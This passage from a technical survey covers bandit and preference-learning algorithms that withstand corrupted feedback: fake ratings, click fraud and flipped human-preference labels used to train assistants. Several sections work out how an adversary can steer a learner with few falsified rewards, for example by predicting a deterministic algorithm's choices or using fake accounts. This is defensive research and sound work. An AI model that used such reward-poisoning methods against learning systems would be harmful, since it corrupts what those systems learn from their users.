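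Papers also differ on whether they measure regret using the true average rewards or the rewards after corruption. True rewards suit click fraud, because a bot's clicks don't reflect what real customers want. Measuring regret on corrupted rewards can make sense when those rewards reflect real experiences, as when diners have a bad evening at the restaurant next to a building site.

A learner's regret can be measured on the true rewards or on the corrupted ones, and the choice changes what the learner can achieve. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, give an example with two arms, one that always gives a reward of 1 and one that always gives 0. In each of the first 2C rounds, the adversary tosses a fair coin and swaps the two rewards if it lands heads, so its changes add up to about C. The learner can't tell the arms apart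 during those rounds, so it picks the worse one about half the time and loses about C in true reward. But the corrupted rewards of both arms average 1/2 in those rounds, so its expected regret on corrupted rewards is zero.

Any algorithm's regret on the true rewards must therefore grow at least in proportion to C, even if the learner knows C. Ito (2021), in *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems*, notes that regret on the true rewards and regret on the corrupted rewards never differ by more than 2C.

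### Why efficient learners are fragile

A learner whose regret grows only like log T tries a worse arm about log T/Δ² times. For the two-style assistant, that is about 1,400 trials over a million rounds, ignoring constants, and the assistant loses only about 140 thumbs-ups. But the learner tries a good arm just as rarely if that arm looks bad.

Suppose an adversary withholds enough thumbs-ups to lower the apparent success rate of detailed answers from 70% to 50%, which is 10 percentage points below that of concise answers. After about 1,400 trials, active arm elimination permanently drops the detailed style. By falsifying about 280 ratings, the adversary makes the assistant lose nearly 100,000 thumbs-ups over the rest of the run.

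UCB1 never drops an arm, but an adversary can still fool it by also falsifying its later tests of the detailed style. These tests are rare, because UCB1 tries an arm that looks 0.1 worse only about 1,400 times over the whole run. Lykouris and colleagues point out that such algorithms choose deterministically, so an adversary who knows the algorithm can predict when it will play the best arm and change only those rewards.

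*Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Zhao, Zhou and Gu, 2021) cites an earlier result that an attacker can also steer linear contextual learners using an amount of corruption that grows logarithmically with the number of rounds.

Choosing randomly means the attack requires much more corruption. If the assistant might write a detailed answer in any round, the adversary has to falsify the reward for detailed answers in every round to keep that style looking bad. Lowering that style's success rate by 20 percentage points for a million rounds would require a C of 200,000 instead of 280.

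### Allowing for a known amount of corruption

If the designers know an upper limit on C, they can make the learner more cautious. Changes that total C can move an average of n rewards by at most C/n, so active arm elimination can add C/n to the margin it usually requires before dropping an arm. With C = 280, the extra margin after 1,400 trials is 0.2. The adversary lowered the success rate of detailed answers by the same amount, so the assistant wouldn't drop them.

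The extra margin falls to the size of the gap after about C/Δ trials, here 2,800. Each trial of a worse arm loses Δ, so the added regret is about C for each worse arm. Wang and colleagues prove a bound of order

Σ log T/Δᵢ + KC,

where Δᵢ is the gap of arm i and the sum runs over the worse arms. Their result holds even if the adversary sees the chosen arm first.

But this caution makes the learner perform worse even when nobody tampers with its rewards. Designers also rarely know C, and the guarantee fails if they assume a value that is too low. The next three algorithms don't require C as an input.

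### Slow layers that overrule fast ones

The algorithm of Lykouris and colleagues runs about log₂ T copies of active arm elimination in parallel, or about 20 for a million rounds. Each copy is called a layer and keeps its own averages. A round works as follows:

1. The learner picks a layer at random, choosing layer ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ) and giving any leftover probability to layer 1.
2. That layer plays whichever of its remaining arms it has tried least, and updates its averages.
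3. If an arm's average is now clearly below another's, the layer drops it, and every faster layer drops it too.

If a layer has no arms left, the learner plays one that a slower layer still has.

Slower layers are exposed to less of the corruption. Layer 9 runs in one round out of 512, and the adversary can't tell which rounds those will be. With a total corruption of 280, the amount in layer 9's rounds is only about 0.5 on average. Every layer's margin allows for corruption of order log T, so layer 9 is very unlikely to drop the best arm.

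Suppose false ratings lead layer 1 to drop the detailed style. Layer 1 then chooses the concise style until a slower layer identifies that style as worse and drops it from all the faster layers. Layer 1 now has no styles left, so the learner uses the detailed style from a slower layer.

This correction can take a long time. Layer 9 needs about 1,400 trials of each style, which at one round in 512 takes about 1.4 million rounds. In general, while the first sufficiently robust layer tests a worse arm once, the faster layers may play it up to about KC times. The resulting bound on expected regret is of order

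Σ (KC + log T) · log(KT)/Δᵢ.

The corruption level is multiplied by the number of arms and divided by the gap, so even a little tampering can make the guarantee very weak.

### Epochs in which no arm is dropped

Gupta and colleagues avoid the division by the gap with an algorithm called BARBAR, short for "Bad Arms get Recourse". It divides the run into epochs, which generally get about four times longer each time. In each epoch, the learner:

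1. gives each arm a number of trials proportional to 1/(estimated gap)², using the estimates from the previous epoch;
2. plays the arms at random in those proportions;
3. estimates the gaps again from this epoch's rewards alone;
4. halves the smallest gap estimate it allows, so that the best-looking arms can get four times as many trials in the next epoch.

An arm that looks bad still gets some trials in every epoch, so its estimate can recover. If false ratings make detailed answers look poor in one epoch, the assistant writes fewer of them in the next, but the new ratings of those answers then correct the estimate.

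Some effect does carry over, because a misleading estimate also changes how accurately the learner measures each arm next time. In the proof, this effect shrinks eightfold with each epoch while the limit on an arm's trials grows fourfold. The added regret therefore halves each time, and its total stays bounded. With high probability, regret is at most of order

KC + Σ log² T/Δᵢ,

leaving out smaller logarithmic factors.

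Gupta and colleagues illustrate the improvement with a hard problem in which every worse arm has a gap of √(K/T). With K = 100 arms and T = 1,000,000 rounds, each gap is 0.01 and regret is of order 10,000 even without corruption. The corruption term in BARBAR's regret doesn't reach that size until C is about 100.

### One rule for random and adversarial rewards

*Tsallis-INF*, by Zimmert and Seldin (2018), comes from research on adversarial bandits, where rewards can follow any pattern. It uses losses, which are 1 minus the reward, and has no layers or epochs.

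For each arm, the learner keeps a running total L of estimated losses. When it plays an arm that had probability w, it divides the observed loss by w and adds the result to that arm's total. The other totals don't change. An arm that the learner plays in one round out of ten therefore has each of its losses counted ten times, which makes the totals correct on average. In round t, the probability of playing arm i is

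wᵢ = t/(Lᵢ − x)²,

where x is the number, below all the totals, that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

With honest ratings, the total for concise answers grows by an average of 0.1 more per round than the total for detailed answers. After 10,000 rounds the difference is about 1,000, and the probability of a concise answer is just under 1%. After a million rounds, that probability is about one in 10,000. In general, a worse arm's probability falls roughly as 1/(Δ²t), so over T rounds the learner tries it about log T/Δ² times, as other efficient learners do.

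The same rule handles false ratings. Suppose an adversary adds 280 to the total loss for detailed answers. Their average advantage of 0.1 per round makes up the difference in about 2,800 rounds. The learner misses out on at most 0.1 thumbs-ups per round in the meantime, or at most about 280 in total. The proof is more complicated, because a single estimated loss can be very large when w is small.

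Measured on the rewards after corruption, Tsallis-INF's regret is at most 4√(KT) + 1 whatever the adversary does. For two styles and a million rounds, this is about 5,700. If the rewards are random apart from corruption of C and there is a single best arm, Zimmert and Seldin also prove a bound of order

Σ log T/Δᵢ + √(C · Σ log T/Δᵢ).

Converting this to true rewards gives C + Σ log T/Δᵢ. They suspected the proof didn't need a single best arm, and Ito reports that later work removed the assumption.

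In simulations with ordinary random rewards averaging about 0.5, Tsallis-INF was only slightly worse than posterior sampling and much better than UCB1. When the averages of all the arms changed over time but the gaps between them stayed fixed, UCB1 and posterior sampling had almost linear regret, while Tsallis-INF's regret stayed logarithmic. Something similar could happen to an assistant if its users became more or less generous with thumbs-ups, even if nobody was trying to deceive it.

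The table compares the guarantees on true rewards. The example has two styles, a gap of 0.1, a million rounds and C = 280.

| Algorithm | Order of the bound | Example, without constants |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel layers | Σ (KC + log T) · log(KT)/Δᵢ | 83,000 |
| BARBAR | KC + Σ log²(KT)/Δᵢ | 2,700 |
| Tsallis-INF | C + Σ log T/Δᵢ | 420 |

Always writing concise answers would lose 100,000, so the guarantee for parallel layers is almost worthless here.

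The constants matter too. With all of them included, Tsallis-INF's guarantee is about 1,900. BARBAR multiplies every number of trials by 1,024 times a logarithm, or about 9,000 in this example if the designers accept a 5% chance that the guarantee fails. Its first three epochs would then last about 18,000, 72,000 and 287,000 rounds, and the fourth would still be running when the million rounds ended. The smallest gap estimate it allows is above 0.1 in all four epochs, so it would use both styles equally often throughout and lose about 50,000. Smaller constants might work well in practice, but the published proof doesn't cover them.

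### Why a √C bound doesn't contradict a linear one

Ito proved that regret on corrupted rewards must be at least of order

K/Δ + √(CK/Δ)

in the worst case, where Δ is the smallest gap. Tsallis-INF's bound matches this up to a factor of log T. To prove it, Ito considered an adversary who makes the arms look more alike instead of reversing their ranking.

This is consistent with the example of Gupta and colleagues, where the loss is proportional to C, because they measure regret on true rewards and Ito measures it on corrupted ones. If C is 10,000 in the two-style example, Tsallis-INF's regret bound is about 1,300 on corrupted rewards, ignoring constants, and about 10,000 on true rewards. The learner can lose a lot of true reward without much regret on corrupted rewards, because the adversary has also lowered the rewards of the arm the learner is compared with.

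A short argument for two arms shows where the square root comes from. Let R be the regret on corrupted rewards and P the regret on true ones. The learner plays the worse arm P/Δ times, and Tsallis-INF keeps R at or below the order of the square root of that number times log T, whatever the rewards. Since P is at most R + 2C,

R ≲ √((R + 2C) · log T/Δ).

Solving this for R gives a bound of order log T/Δ + √(C log T/Δ). Because √(ab) is at most (a + b)/2, the √C bound implies the linear bound on true rewards. Ito notes that the reverse doesn't hold.

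Lykouris and colleagues prove another linear lower bound, which does use corrupted rewards, for learners whose regret is logarithmic without corruption. With two arms, such a learner tries the worse arm so rarely that there must be a long period in which it tries that arm only a few times. An adversary can make the best arm look worse in every round before that period and then stop. With constant probability, the learner keeps choosing the wrong arm and has regret of order C.

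This result describes what can happen in a single run, whereas the √C bound applies to expected performance. A learner can have negative regret on corrupted rewards, because it can do better than any single arm by switching arms at the right moments. Lucky runs can therefore cancel out unlucky ones in the average.

A company launches a product only once, so it may care more about avoiding a bad run than about the average result. BARBAR and the parallel layers have an advantage over Tsallis-INF here because their guarantees hold with high probability. But regret can't be negative when it is measured with true average rewards, so an expected regret of 1,900 still means that the chance of regret above 19,000 is at most one in ten.

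### Removing the factor of K

BARBAR's bound contains KC, while the lower bound on true rewards contains only C, so with 1,000 arms these terms differ by a factor of 1,000. Gupta and colleagues showed that BARBAR can lose this much. In their example, one arm gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0. The adversary makes the good arm give 0 for a whole epoch, using a total corruption of C. All the arms then look equally good, so the next epoch becomes about K times longer than it otherwise would be. BARBAR plays every arm about C times in that epoch and loses around (K − 1)C.

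They left open whether some algorithm could avoid the factor of K without extra information. They could remove it if the learner knew the smallest gap, the best arm's mean reward or C, or if all the corruption came at the start, even if the learner didn't know when it would stop. In the second case, the learner can restart active arm elimination at rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, discarding the old data each time.

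Tsallis-INF already avoids the factor of K, but Liu, Wang and Fang wanted a simpler algorithm. In *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits* (2025), they object that Tsallis-INF has to solve an optimisation problem in every round. Zimmert and Seldin say a few steps of a standard numerical method are enough to solve it, so the extra computation is unlikely to matter for an assistant with two styles.

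Adapting BARBAR to feedback that arrives in batches may be harder. Hu and Chen (2025) give this as one reason for their algorithm, BARBAT, in *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits*. BARBAT fixes the length of every epoch in advance, so an adversary can't lengthen them. It gives arms that look worse about as many trials as BARBAR does, and gives all the remaining rounds to the arm that did best in the previous epoch.

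This would be costly if that arm were often the wrong one, so BARBAT uses stricter error limits as the epochs get longer. Its regret is of order

C + Σ log² T/Δᵢ,

apart from a term that doesn't grow with T. If feedback arrives in M batches, their version for that setting multiplies C by T^(1/(M+3)), which is about 1.8 for 21 batches over a million rounds. The ordinary learning term grows more, by a factor of at least T^(4/(M+3)), or 10 in this case.

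Hu and Chen say that BARBAT resolves the open question, but it wasn't the first algorithm to remove the factor of K. Liu and colleagues list two variants of BARBAR from 2021 that already had C in place of KC.

Liu and colleagues analyse SAMBA, an existing algorithm that adjusts each arm's probability slightly after every reward. A false reward enters the calculation only once, and later rewards gradually undo its effect. They prove a bound of order K log T/Δ + C/Δ, which removes one of BARBAT's logarithms. They call the bound optimal, which is true only if the gap Δ is treated as a constant. When Δ is 0.1, the corruption term is ten times C. The theorem also requires a step size below a limit that depends on Δ, so designers need to know something about the gap in advance.

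### When the adversary moves last

None of these improvements solves the problem if the adversary sees which arm the learner chose before corrupting the reward, because choosing at random no longer helps. Wang and colleagues prove that regret must then be at least of order KC, even if the learner knows C.

Suppose one arm gives a reward of 1, the others give 0, and the adversary changes the 1 to a 0 the first C times the learner plays the good arm. The learner doesn't know which arm is good, so it may have to play every arm about C times before it sees a reward of 1. An adversary that had to act before the learner's arm was drawn would have to change the good arm's reward in every round, so it would use up its C changes after C rounds.

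If the learner doesn't know C, Wang and colleagues' best additive bound is of order √(KT) + KC², ignoring logarithmic factors. For the two-style assistant, the KC² term reaches 100,000 when C is only about 220, which makes the guarantee useless.

There is also a limit on how much corruption any learner can withstand. If an algorithm has regret R without corruption, an adversary who sees each choice before corrupting its reward can force linear regret with a corruption budget of order R. An algorithm with logarithmic regret can therefore fail under an amount of corruption that grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. To withstand more, it has to explore more, which raises its regret when the rewards are uncorrupted.

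Real attackers may fall somewhere between the two models. A fake account sees the assistant's answer before rating it, but it can't change anyone else's rating. Suppose 5% of users are fake and give a thumbs-up to every concise answer but never to a detailed one. The apparent success rate becomes 66.5% for detailed answers and 62% for concise ones, so detailed answers still look better. The ranking reverses only when fake accounts exceed about 9% of users. At launch, when there are few real users, a small group could easily exceed that share.

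## Do the corruption guarantees hold for contexts, features and human preferences?

The guarantees carry over to these settings in much the same form. Regret is at most the learner's regret without corruption plus a term proportional to C. But that term also grows with the number of features, and the designers usually have to say in advance how much corruption they expect.

### When the available actions keep changing

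The algorithms in the previous section compare a fixed set of arms over thousands of trials. A news site can't do this because its articles change daily. Dropping an article doesn't help the site choose among tomorrow's articles, and an epoch long enough to recheck its click rate might outlast the article. The site's problem is a contextual bandit, where the learner has to use features to apply what it has learned to new articles.

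*Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) explains why elimination works with features only if the list of actions is fixed. Bogunovic and colleagues had adapted phased elimination to corrupted rewards in 2021. Their learner spreads many trials over a well-chosen set of actions, so that no single reward has much influence on the fit. This requires playing the same actions repeatedly, which a changing list doesn't allow.

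Bogunovic and colleagues also found that a simple greedy learner tolerates corruption if the features of the available actions vary enough at random in every direction. This variation gives the learner information it would otherwise have to explore to get. The assumption is too strict for general use, according to He and colleagues.

Zhao and colleagues did without it. When the designers know C, their learner runs an optimistic algorithm with a margin wide enough to allow for the corruption. When they don't, it also keeps about 20 separate sets of estimates and gives each a different share of the data, much like the parallel layers of Lykouris and colleagues. The guarantees are weak because C multiplies the whole bound, which is of order Cd√T for known C and C²d√T for unknown C. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no learner can lose more than a million over a million rounds. With 20 features,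 the bound for known C reaches that limit when C is 50, and the bound for unknown C reaches it when C is about 7.

### Counting uncertain observations less

He and colleagues found a way to add the effect of C instead of multiplying by it. Their learner predicts rewards by ridge regression, which chooses the coefficients θ, one for each feature, that minimise

λ‖θ‖² + Σ w_s (θ·x_s − r_s)².

Here x_s is the list of features of the action played in round s, r_s is the observed reward, and λ is a constant that discourages large coefficients. Ordinary ridge regression gives every observation a weight w_s of 1. He and colleagues instead use

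w_s = min{1, α/u_s},

where α is a threshold that the designers set and u_s is the learner's uncertainty about the action when it played it. In symbols, u_s = √(x_sᵀ Σ_s⁻¹ x_s), where the matrix Σ_s is λ times the identity matrix plus the sum of w·x·xᵀ over earlier rounds. The uncertainty is high when the action's features point in a direction that the learner has rarely tried.

If an adversary changes a reward by c, the estimate moves by at most |c|·w·u, measured on the scale of the learner's confidence margin. Here w is the reward's weight in the regression and u is the learner's uncertainty about the action. Ordinary regression weights every reward equally, so a false reward can do the most damage when the action is unfamiliar. Weighted regression chooses w so that w·u is at most α. One false reward then moves the estimate by at most α|c|, and all of them together move it by at most αC,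 where C is the sum of |c| over all rewards.

The regret bound then follows in three steps, leaving out logarithms and taking the noise to have a scale of 1:

1. The learner's prediction for an action is off by at most β times its uncertainty about that action. Noise contributes about √d to β, and corruption contributes at most αC. With α = √d/C, the two contributions are equal, so β is of order √d, as it would be without corruption.
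2. The learner plays the action with the highest prediction plus margin, so it loses at most 2βu in a round. Over the rounds with full weight, the uncertainties add up to at most about √(dT). Multiplying by β gives d√T.
3. In a round with reduced weight, w = α/u, so u = w·u²/α. The terms w·u² add up to only about d over the whole run, so the uncertainties add up to at most d/α, which is C√d. Multiplying by β gives dC.

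Regret is therefore at most of order

d√T + dC.

For d = 20 and T = 1,000,000, the first term is 20,000. If C is 1,000, the second term is also 20,000, which doubles the bound. That much corruption could mean 1,000 completely false clicks, or one in every thousand rounds. If the learner used ordinary regression and widened its margin by C, step 2 would add a term of C√(dT), or about 4.5 million.

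The weights can be very small. Suppose the 20 features are topics, each article belongs to exactly one, and λ is 1. With C = 1,000, the threshold α and the weight on the first article about any topic are both about 0.0045. If the first reward is too high by 1, that error raises the topic's estimate by about 0.0045, compared with 0.5 under ordinary ridge regression. But true rewards also get little weight at first, and an article's reward gets full weight only after its topic has been tried about 100,000 times.

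No algorithm can do much better against an adversary who sees each action before changing its reward. Bogunovic and colleagues proved that regret must be at least of order dC in the worst case, even if the learner knows C. When each topic has its own feature, the topics are in effect arms, and dC is the same limit as the KC for arms. Against a weaker adversary, who must commit to its changes before the learner acts, Liu's work on corruption-robust linear bandits reduces the corruption term to √d·C, where C adds up the largest change to any action's reward in each round. In the example, the term falls from 20,000 to about 4,500.

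He and colleagues also prove a regret bound of order d²/Δ + dC for problems in which every inferior action is worse than the best by at least Δ. With a gap of 0.1, the d²/Δ term is 4,000, while the corruption term dC is still 20,000. Clearer differences between articles therefore reduce the regret from learning without reducing the corruption term.

The method handles model error less well. Treating a model error of ε as corruption adds dεT to the regret bound, compared with √d·εT for the best methods for misspecified models. For the earlier news site with 100 features, the bound rises from 0.1 to 1 per round, which is too large to guarantee anything. He et al. leave open whether one algorithm can achieve the best rate for both problems.

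### The price of not knowing C

The threshold α depends on the amount of corruption, C. When C is unknown, He and colleagues set α using an assumed upper limit on C. If C stays within that limit, regret is of order d√T plus d times the limit. If C exceeds it, the theorem guarantees nothing better than linear regret.

| Assumed limit on C | Bound if C stays within it (d = 20, T = 1,000,000) |
|---|---|
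| 100 | 22,000 |
| 1,000 | 40,000 |
| 10,000 | 220,000 |

A natural choice is √T, here 1,000, because it makes the two terms equal. Regret then stays of order d√T for any corruption up to √T, but the guarantee no longer holds above that level.

He et al. prove that this sudden loss is unavoidable. As with separate arms, an adversary who sees the learner's actions can force linear regret. Here the adversary needs a corruption level of only about R/d, where R is the learner's regret without corruption. For a learner with the best possible uncorrupted regret, d√T, that level is again about √T.

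For example, suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 1/2 and 20 other actions give 0. A learner that loses at most 20,000 over a million rounds without corruption can try the other actions at most 40,000 times in total, so it tries at least one of them no more than 2,000 times. Now suppose that this action really gives 1. An adversary can change each 1 that the learner sees to a 0, using a total corruption of at most 2,000. The learner then sees the same rewards as before, so it stays with the safe action and loses 1/2 in nearly every round.

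This limit doesn't apply to the weaker adversary. For that case, Wei, Dann and Zimmert published COBE in 2022, a model-selection method that adapts an algorithm requiring a known C to work when C is unknown. According to He and colleagues, combining COBE with their weighted regression gives regret of order d√T + dC against the weaker adversary, so not knowing C adds only logarithmic factors.

The two base algorithms that Wei, Dann and Zimmert used themselves are less attractive. One has a bound of order d^4.5·√T + d⁴C and is too slow to run in practice. With 20 features, d^4.5 is about 700,000, so the bound is useless for a million rounds. The other replaces C with √(T·Σc²), where Σc² is the sum of the squared changes. Over a million rounds, 100 ratings that are each wrong by 1 make this term 10,000 instead of 100.

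A company therefore has to determine whether attackers can respond to individual outputs. Any user who rates an answer can. If attackers can do this, the company has to choose a limit on corruption, and the guarantee doesn't hold above that limit.

### Posterior sampling with an allowance for tampering

Posterior sampling has no margin to widen, so it needs a different fix. The learner can't compute its true posterior, because that depends on rewards it never saw. *Robust Thompson Sampling Algorithms Against Reward Poisoning Attacks* replaces it with a pseudo-posterior, a distribution that allows for possible tampering and that the learner samples from as usual.

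For separate arms, the pseudo-posterior of an arm with k trials is a normal distribution with mean

(sum of observed rewards + C)/(k + 1)

and variance 1/(k + 1). In effect, the learner assumes that the adversary has spent its whole budget on making this arm look bad. It makes the same assumption about every arm, but the allowance shrinks as an arm gets more trials.

The allowance defeats the earlier attack on the two-style assistant, in which an adversary with C = 280 lowered the apparent success rate of detailed answers to 50% over 1,400 trials. It raises the mean of the pseudo-posterior for detailed answers to 70%. If the assistant has given 100,000 concise answers by then, their allowance is about 0.3 percentage points, so their mean is 60.3%. The assistant is therefore almost certain to draw a higher value for detailed answers than for concise ones and try a detailed answer.

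When the designers know C, expected regret with K arms is at most of order √(KT log K) + KC. For the two-style assistant and a million rounds, that is about 1,200 plus 560. When they don't know C, they can assume an upper limit on C of √(T log K / K), which makes the two terms equal and is about 590 here. As with weighted regression, the guarantee no longer holds if the corruption exceeds the limit.

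These figures leave out the constants, and one constant in the proof is 72(e⁶⁴ + 5), which is more than 10²⁹. With that constant included, the theorem gives no useful guarantee for any system that could exist. The paper acknowledges that the constant is large and uses simulations to argue that the actual loss is small.

For linear contextual problems, the learner draws its coefficients from a normal distribution centred on He and colleagues' weighted estimate. If C is known, its regret is of order d√(dT) + d√d·C. If the designers instead assume that C is √T, regret is of order d√(dT) as long as the true C is at most √T. Both terms in the bound for known C are √d times larger than with the optimistic algorithm, which for d = 20 raises the bound from 40,000 to about 180,000. The earlier guarantees for inflated posteriors had the same factor of √d, so it comes from posterior sampling, not the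 corruption.

The simulations used five actions, five features and 5,000 rounds, with two known attacks. At a corruption level C of 200, ordinary posterior sampling and LinUCB almost never found the best action, while the robust version of posterior sampling soon chose it nearly every time, even when it wasn't given C. The theorem doesn't cover the result for unknown C, because 200 is well above √T, about 71. The robust sampler did slightly worse than the optimistic algorithm when C was known and much better when C was unknown and large. But the robust sampler's regret also began to rise steeply at some corruption level, and tests with two fixed attacks don't show what a more capable adversary could achieve.

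### Extreme rewards and limited budgets

The theorems so far assume that uncorrupted rewards rarely fall far from their average. This assumption fits thumbs-ups, which are always 0 or 1, but not amounts such as sales. One customer can outspend thousands of others, so a large uncorrupted value can look like a corrupted one.

In 2025, Yu and colleagues handled corruption and this kind of noise together, provided the noise has finite variance. They also allowed some nonlinearity by using generalised linear models, in which the expected reward is a fixed curve applied to the weighted sum of the features. An S-shaped curve, for example, can turn any sum into a click probability. With noise of constant scale, their bound is again of order d√T + dC (counting C as at least 1). However, each update refits the model to all the past data, so the learner slows down as it runs.

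*Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption and Heavy-Tailed Noise* (Tani and Futami, 2026) returns to linear models and removes both limitations. Its learner uses the Huber loss, which grows with the square of small prediction errors but only in proportion to large ones. This limits how much an extreme reward can change the estimate. Like He and colleagues' method, the learner also gives less weight to rewards from unfamiliar actions. The computation needed for each update doesn't grow with the length of the run.

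If the noise has a finite moment of order 1 + m, for some m between 0 and 1, regret is at most of order

d·T^(1/(1+m)) + d·T^((1−m)/(2(1+m)))·C

for C of at least 1. With m = 1, the variance is finite and this is d√T + dC. With m = 1/2, a million rounds, 20 features and C = 1,000, each term rises from 20,000 to 200,000. Each unit of corruption can then cost ten times as much, because it is harder to tell from honest noise.

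Tani and Futami's result for unknown C requires the designers to supply an upper limit, which replaces C in the bound, although they write that their algorithm needs no prior knowledge of C. In their simulations of 5,000 rounds, the new algorithm had about the same regret as Yu and colleagues' algorithm when the variance was finite, and it ran several orders of magnitude faster. When the variance was infinite, the older algorithm's regret grew almost linearly even without corruption.

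False feedback can also misreport how much of a limited resource an action uses. Suppose an advertiser has a fixed budget, and its records show an expensive ad as cheap. The learner will favour that ad and misjudge how much money is left. *Corruption-Robust Sparse Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsack Constraints* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem when only a few of many features matter. Its learner gives each limited resource a weight and plays the action with the highest optimistic reward estimate after subtracting the weighted resource use. It stops when a safety check on the recorded budget fails.

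Regret over T rounds is of order √T + Γ, where Γ is a designer-supplied limit on total corruption, with false costs weighted by the resource prices. This bound treats the number of relevant features and other properties of the problem as fixed, and requires the learner's own choices to produce informative data about each action. If the learner has to force exploration instead, the bound becomes T^(2/3) + Γ·T^(1/3), so over a million rounds a unit of corruption can add up to 100 times as much regret.

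The learner never exceeds its recorded budget, and its true overspend is at most the total error in the records. No estimation method could eliminate that overspend, because the records are the learner's only information about spending.

All these results also assume that the features are correct, so they don't cover an adversary who mislabels an article's topic. Ding, Hsieh and Sharpnack published a method in 2022 for handling attacks on contexts as well as rewards, but Zhao and colleagues argued that the 2021 version of the proof was flawed.

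### Comparisons in place of scores

Language-model developers often ask people which of two answers is better instead of asking for a score. The usual theory assumes that each answer has a hidden reward r, and that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability

σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ, the link function, is an S-shaped curve that equals 1/2 when the rewards are equal. Corruption then means flipping the label, so that the learner records B as the winner when the person chose A. In this setting, C usually counts flipped labels.

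Much of the early work concerned fixed datasets. R³M (Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) treats false labels as rare outliers. According to *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026), it fits a reward model with a penalty that favours explanations in which only a few comparisons are mislabelled, and its guarantees hold when the number of outliers grows more slowly than the number of comparisons. R³M doesn't address a learner whose actions determine which comparisons it sees next.

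In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Ni and Lai (2026) analyse a learner of that kind in a Markov decision process, where each action affects the situation the learner faces next, as a reply affects the rest of a conversation. The learner completes T episodes, each a full run through the process. After each episode, someone compares the result with a fixed reference, and an adversary who sees the answer may flip it, up to C times in total.

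The learner tries to maximise the conditional value at risk, which is the average reward over the worst fraction q of outcomes. With q = 0.2, this measure covers only the worst 20% of cases, where a medical assistant might do badly even if its overall average is good.

Ni and Lai use nearly the same weights as He and colleagues. The learner sets a comparison's weight before it sees the label, so that a flip on an unfamiliar kind of episode can't move the reward estimate far. If the learner knows how actions lead from one situation to the next, regret is at most of order

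(d/κ)·√(T/q) + dC/(κq),

where κ is the smallest slope of the link function over the range of possible reward differences. A small κ makes learning slow because comparisons become uninformative when one answer is much better than the other. Under the common logistic curve, the slope is 0.25 when two answers are equally good and about 0.018 when their rewards differ by 4. At that distance the better answer already wins 98% of the time, so making it better still hardly changes the labels.

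Flipped labels also do more damage when the objective focuses on bad outcomes. With q = 0.2, the first term is about 2.2 times as large as it would be for the ordinary average, but the corruption term is 5 times as large. An average over the worst fifth of outcomes gives each of them five times its usual weight, so an error in their estimated rewards counts five times as much.

If the learner must also learn how its actions change the situation, the bound gains a term that grows like √T/q. Suppose a disaster has a reward of 0 and every other outcome has a reward of 1. If the chance of disaster is 5%, the average reward over the worst 20% of outcomes is 0.75. Underestimating that chance by one percentage point raises the estimated average to 0.8. The theorem assumes that the adversary can flip labels but can't falsify the learner's record of what happened in an episode.

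Ni and Lai tested the method on a small simulated problem with two-step episodes, nine possible strategies and four outcomes. They ran 6,000 episodes with q = 0.2 and 20 flipped labels, one in every 300. They mainly compared it with a version without the weights, which allowed for the same number of flips by widening its confidence margin.

| Learner | Average regret, effects of actions known | Average regret, effects of actions unknown |
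|---|---|---|
| With weights | 2,603 to 2,700 | 3,559 to 3,630 |
| Without weights | 5,367 to 5,505 | 5,943 to 6,026 |

The ranges cover four kinds of attack, with ten runs of each. When the learner knew the effects of actions, the weights roughly halved regret and helped in every run. This is good evidence that weighting works better than a wider margin alone, though it comes from only one invented problem.

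A third learner did not account for corruption. Ni and Lai report that it could have lower regret than either robust version, because its narrower margin led it to explore less. In every run, its confidence set had failed to contain the true rewards by 80 flips. A designer who looked only at regret over a few thousand episodes might therefore prefer this learner despite its lack of a valid guarantee, and might do well with it until it faced a more effective attack.

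### Several imperfect sources

Developers often combine labels from several raters, experts and reward models. Shi and colleagues ask how much this helps when each source is somewhat wrong. In each of T episodes, each of M sources chooses between the learner's result and one from a reference policy. A source's probability of preferring the learner's result may differ from an ideal judge's, but the differences for any one source add up to at most ω over all the episodes. Regret here is the loss in the ideal judge's probability of preferring the learner's result.

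Shi and colleagues give an algorithm with regret of order

√(T/M) + ω,

treating the complexity of the problem as fixed. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on the larger of the two terms by more than logarithmic factors. With a million episodes and ω = 100, a single source gives 1,000 + 100, and four sources give 500 + 100. At 100 sources the two terms are equal, and adding more has little further effect, because averaging reduces random disagreement but not shared error. The first term also assumes that the sources' random errors are independent. Raters who copy one another would reduce it less.

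Ignoring the imperfection can lead to much higher regret. Shi and colleagues construct a problem in which a learner that pools all the labels, treats them as unbiased and acts optimistically has regret of order ω√T, up to a maximum of T. For the same million episodes, that is 100,000 instead of a few hundred.

The algorithm again gives less weight to uncertain comparisons, but it measures uncertainty differently because the reward model needn't be linear. A new comparison counts as uncertain if two reward models that both fit the earlier comparisons reasonably well make very different predictions about it. The algorithm also keeps only a sample of past comparisons, in which more influential ones are more likely to be kept, because a few unusual episodes could otherwise make the estimates unstable.

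A similar weighting applies to the learner's records of what its actions do. No source can falsify these records, but biased labels change how the learner behaves, and therefore which situations it visits and what data it collects. Without the extra weights, this indirect effect could bring back the factor of √T.

Shi and colleagues motivate their work with lasting disagreements, such as raters who prefer different answer lengths, or safety engineers and passengers who judge a self-driving car by different standards. These are difficult cases for the theorem. If a rater leans towards longer answers by one percentage point in every comparison, ω reaches 10,000 after a million episodes and keeps growing in proportion to T. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret when ω grows this way. Ignoring constants, their bound allows a loss of about one percentage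 point per episode, however many comparisons the learner collects.

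## What can be learned when the feedback is wrong in a systematic way?

A learner can't correct a systematic error using only the feedback that contains it. It needs a second source of evidence or a sound assumption about where the errors are. The guarantees for corrupted rewards don't help, because a bias that recurs in every round makes the corruption level C grow in proportion to the number of rounds, T.

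### Users who overrate flattery

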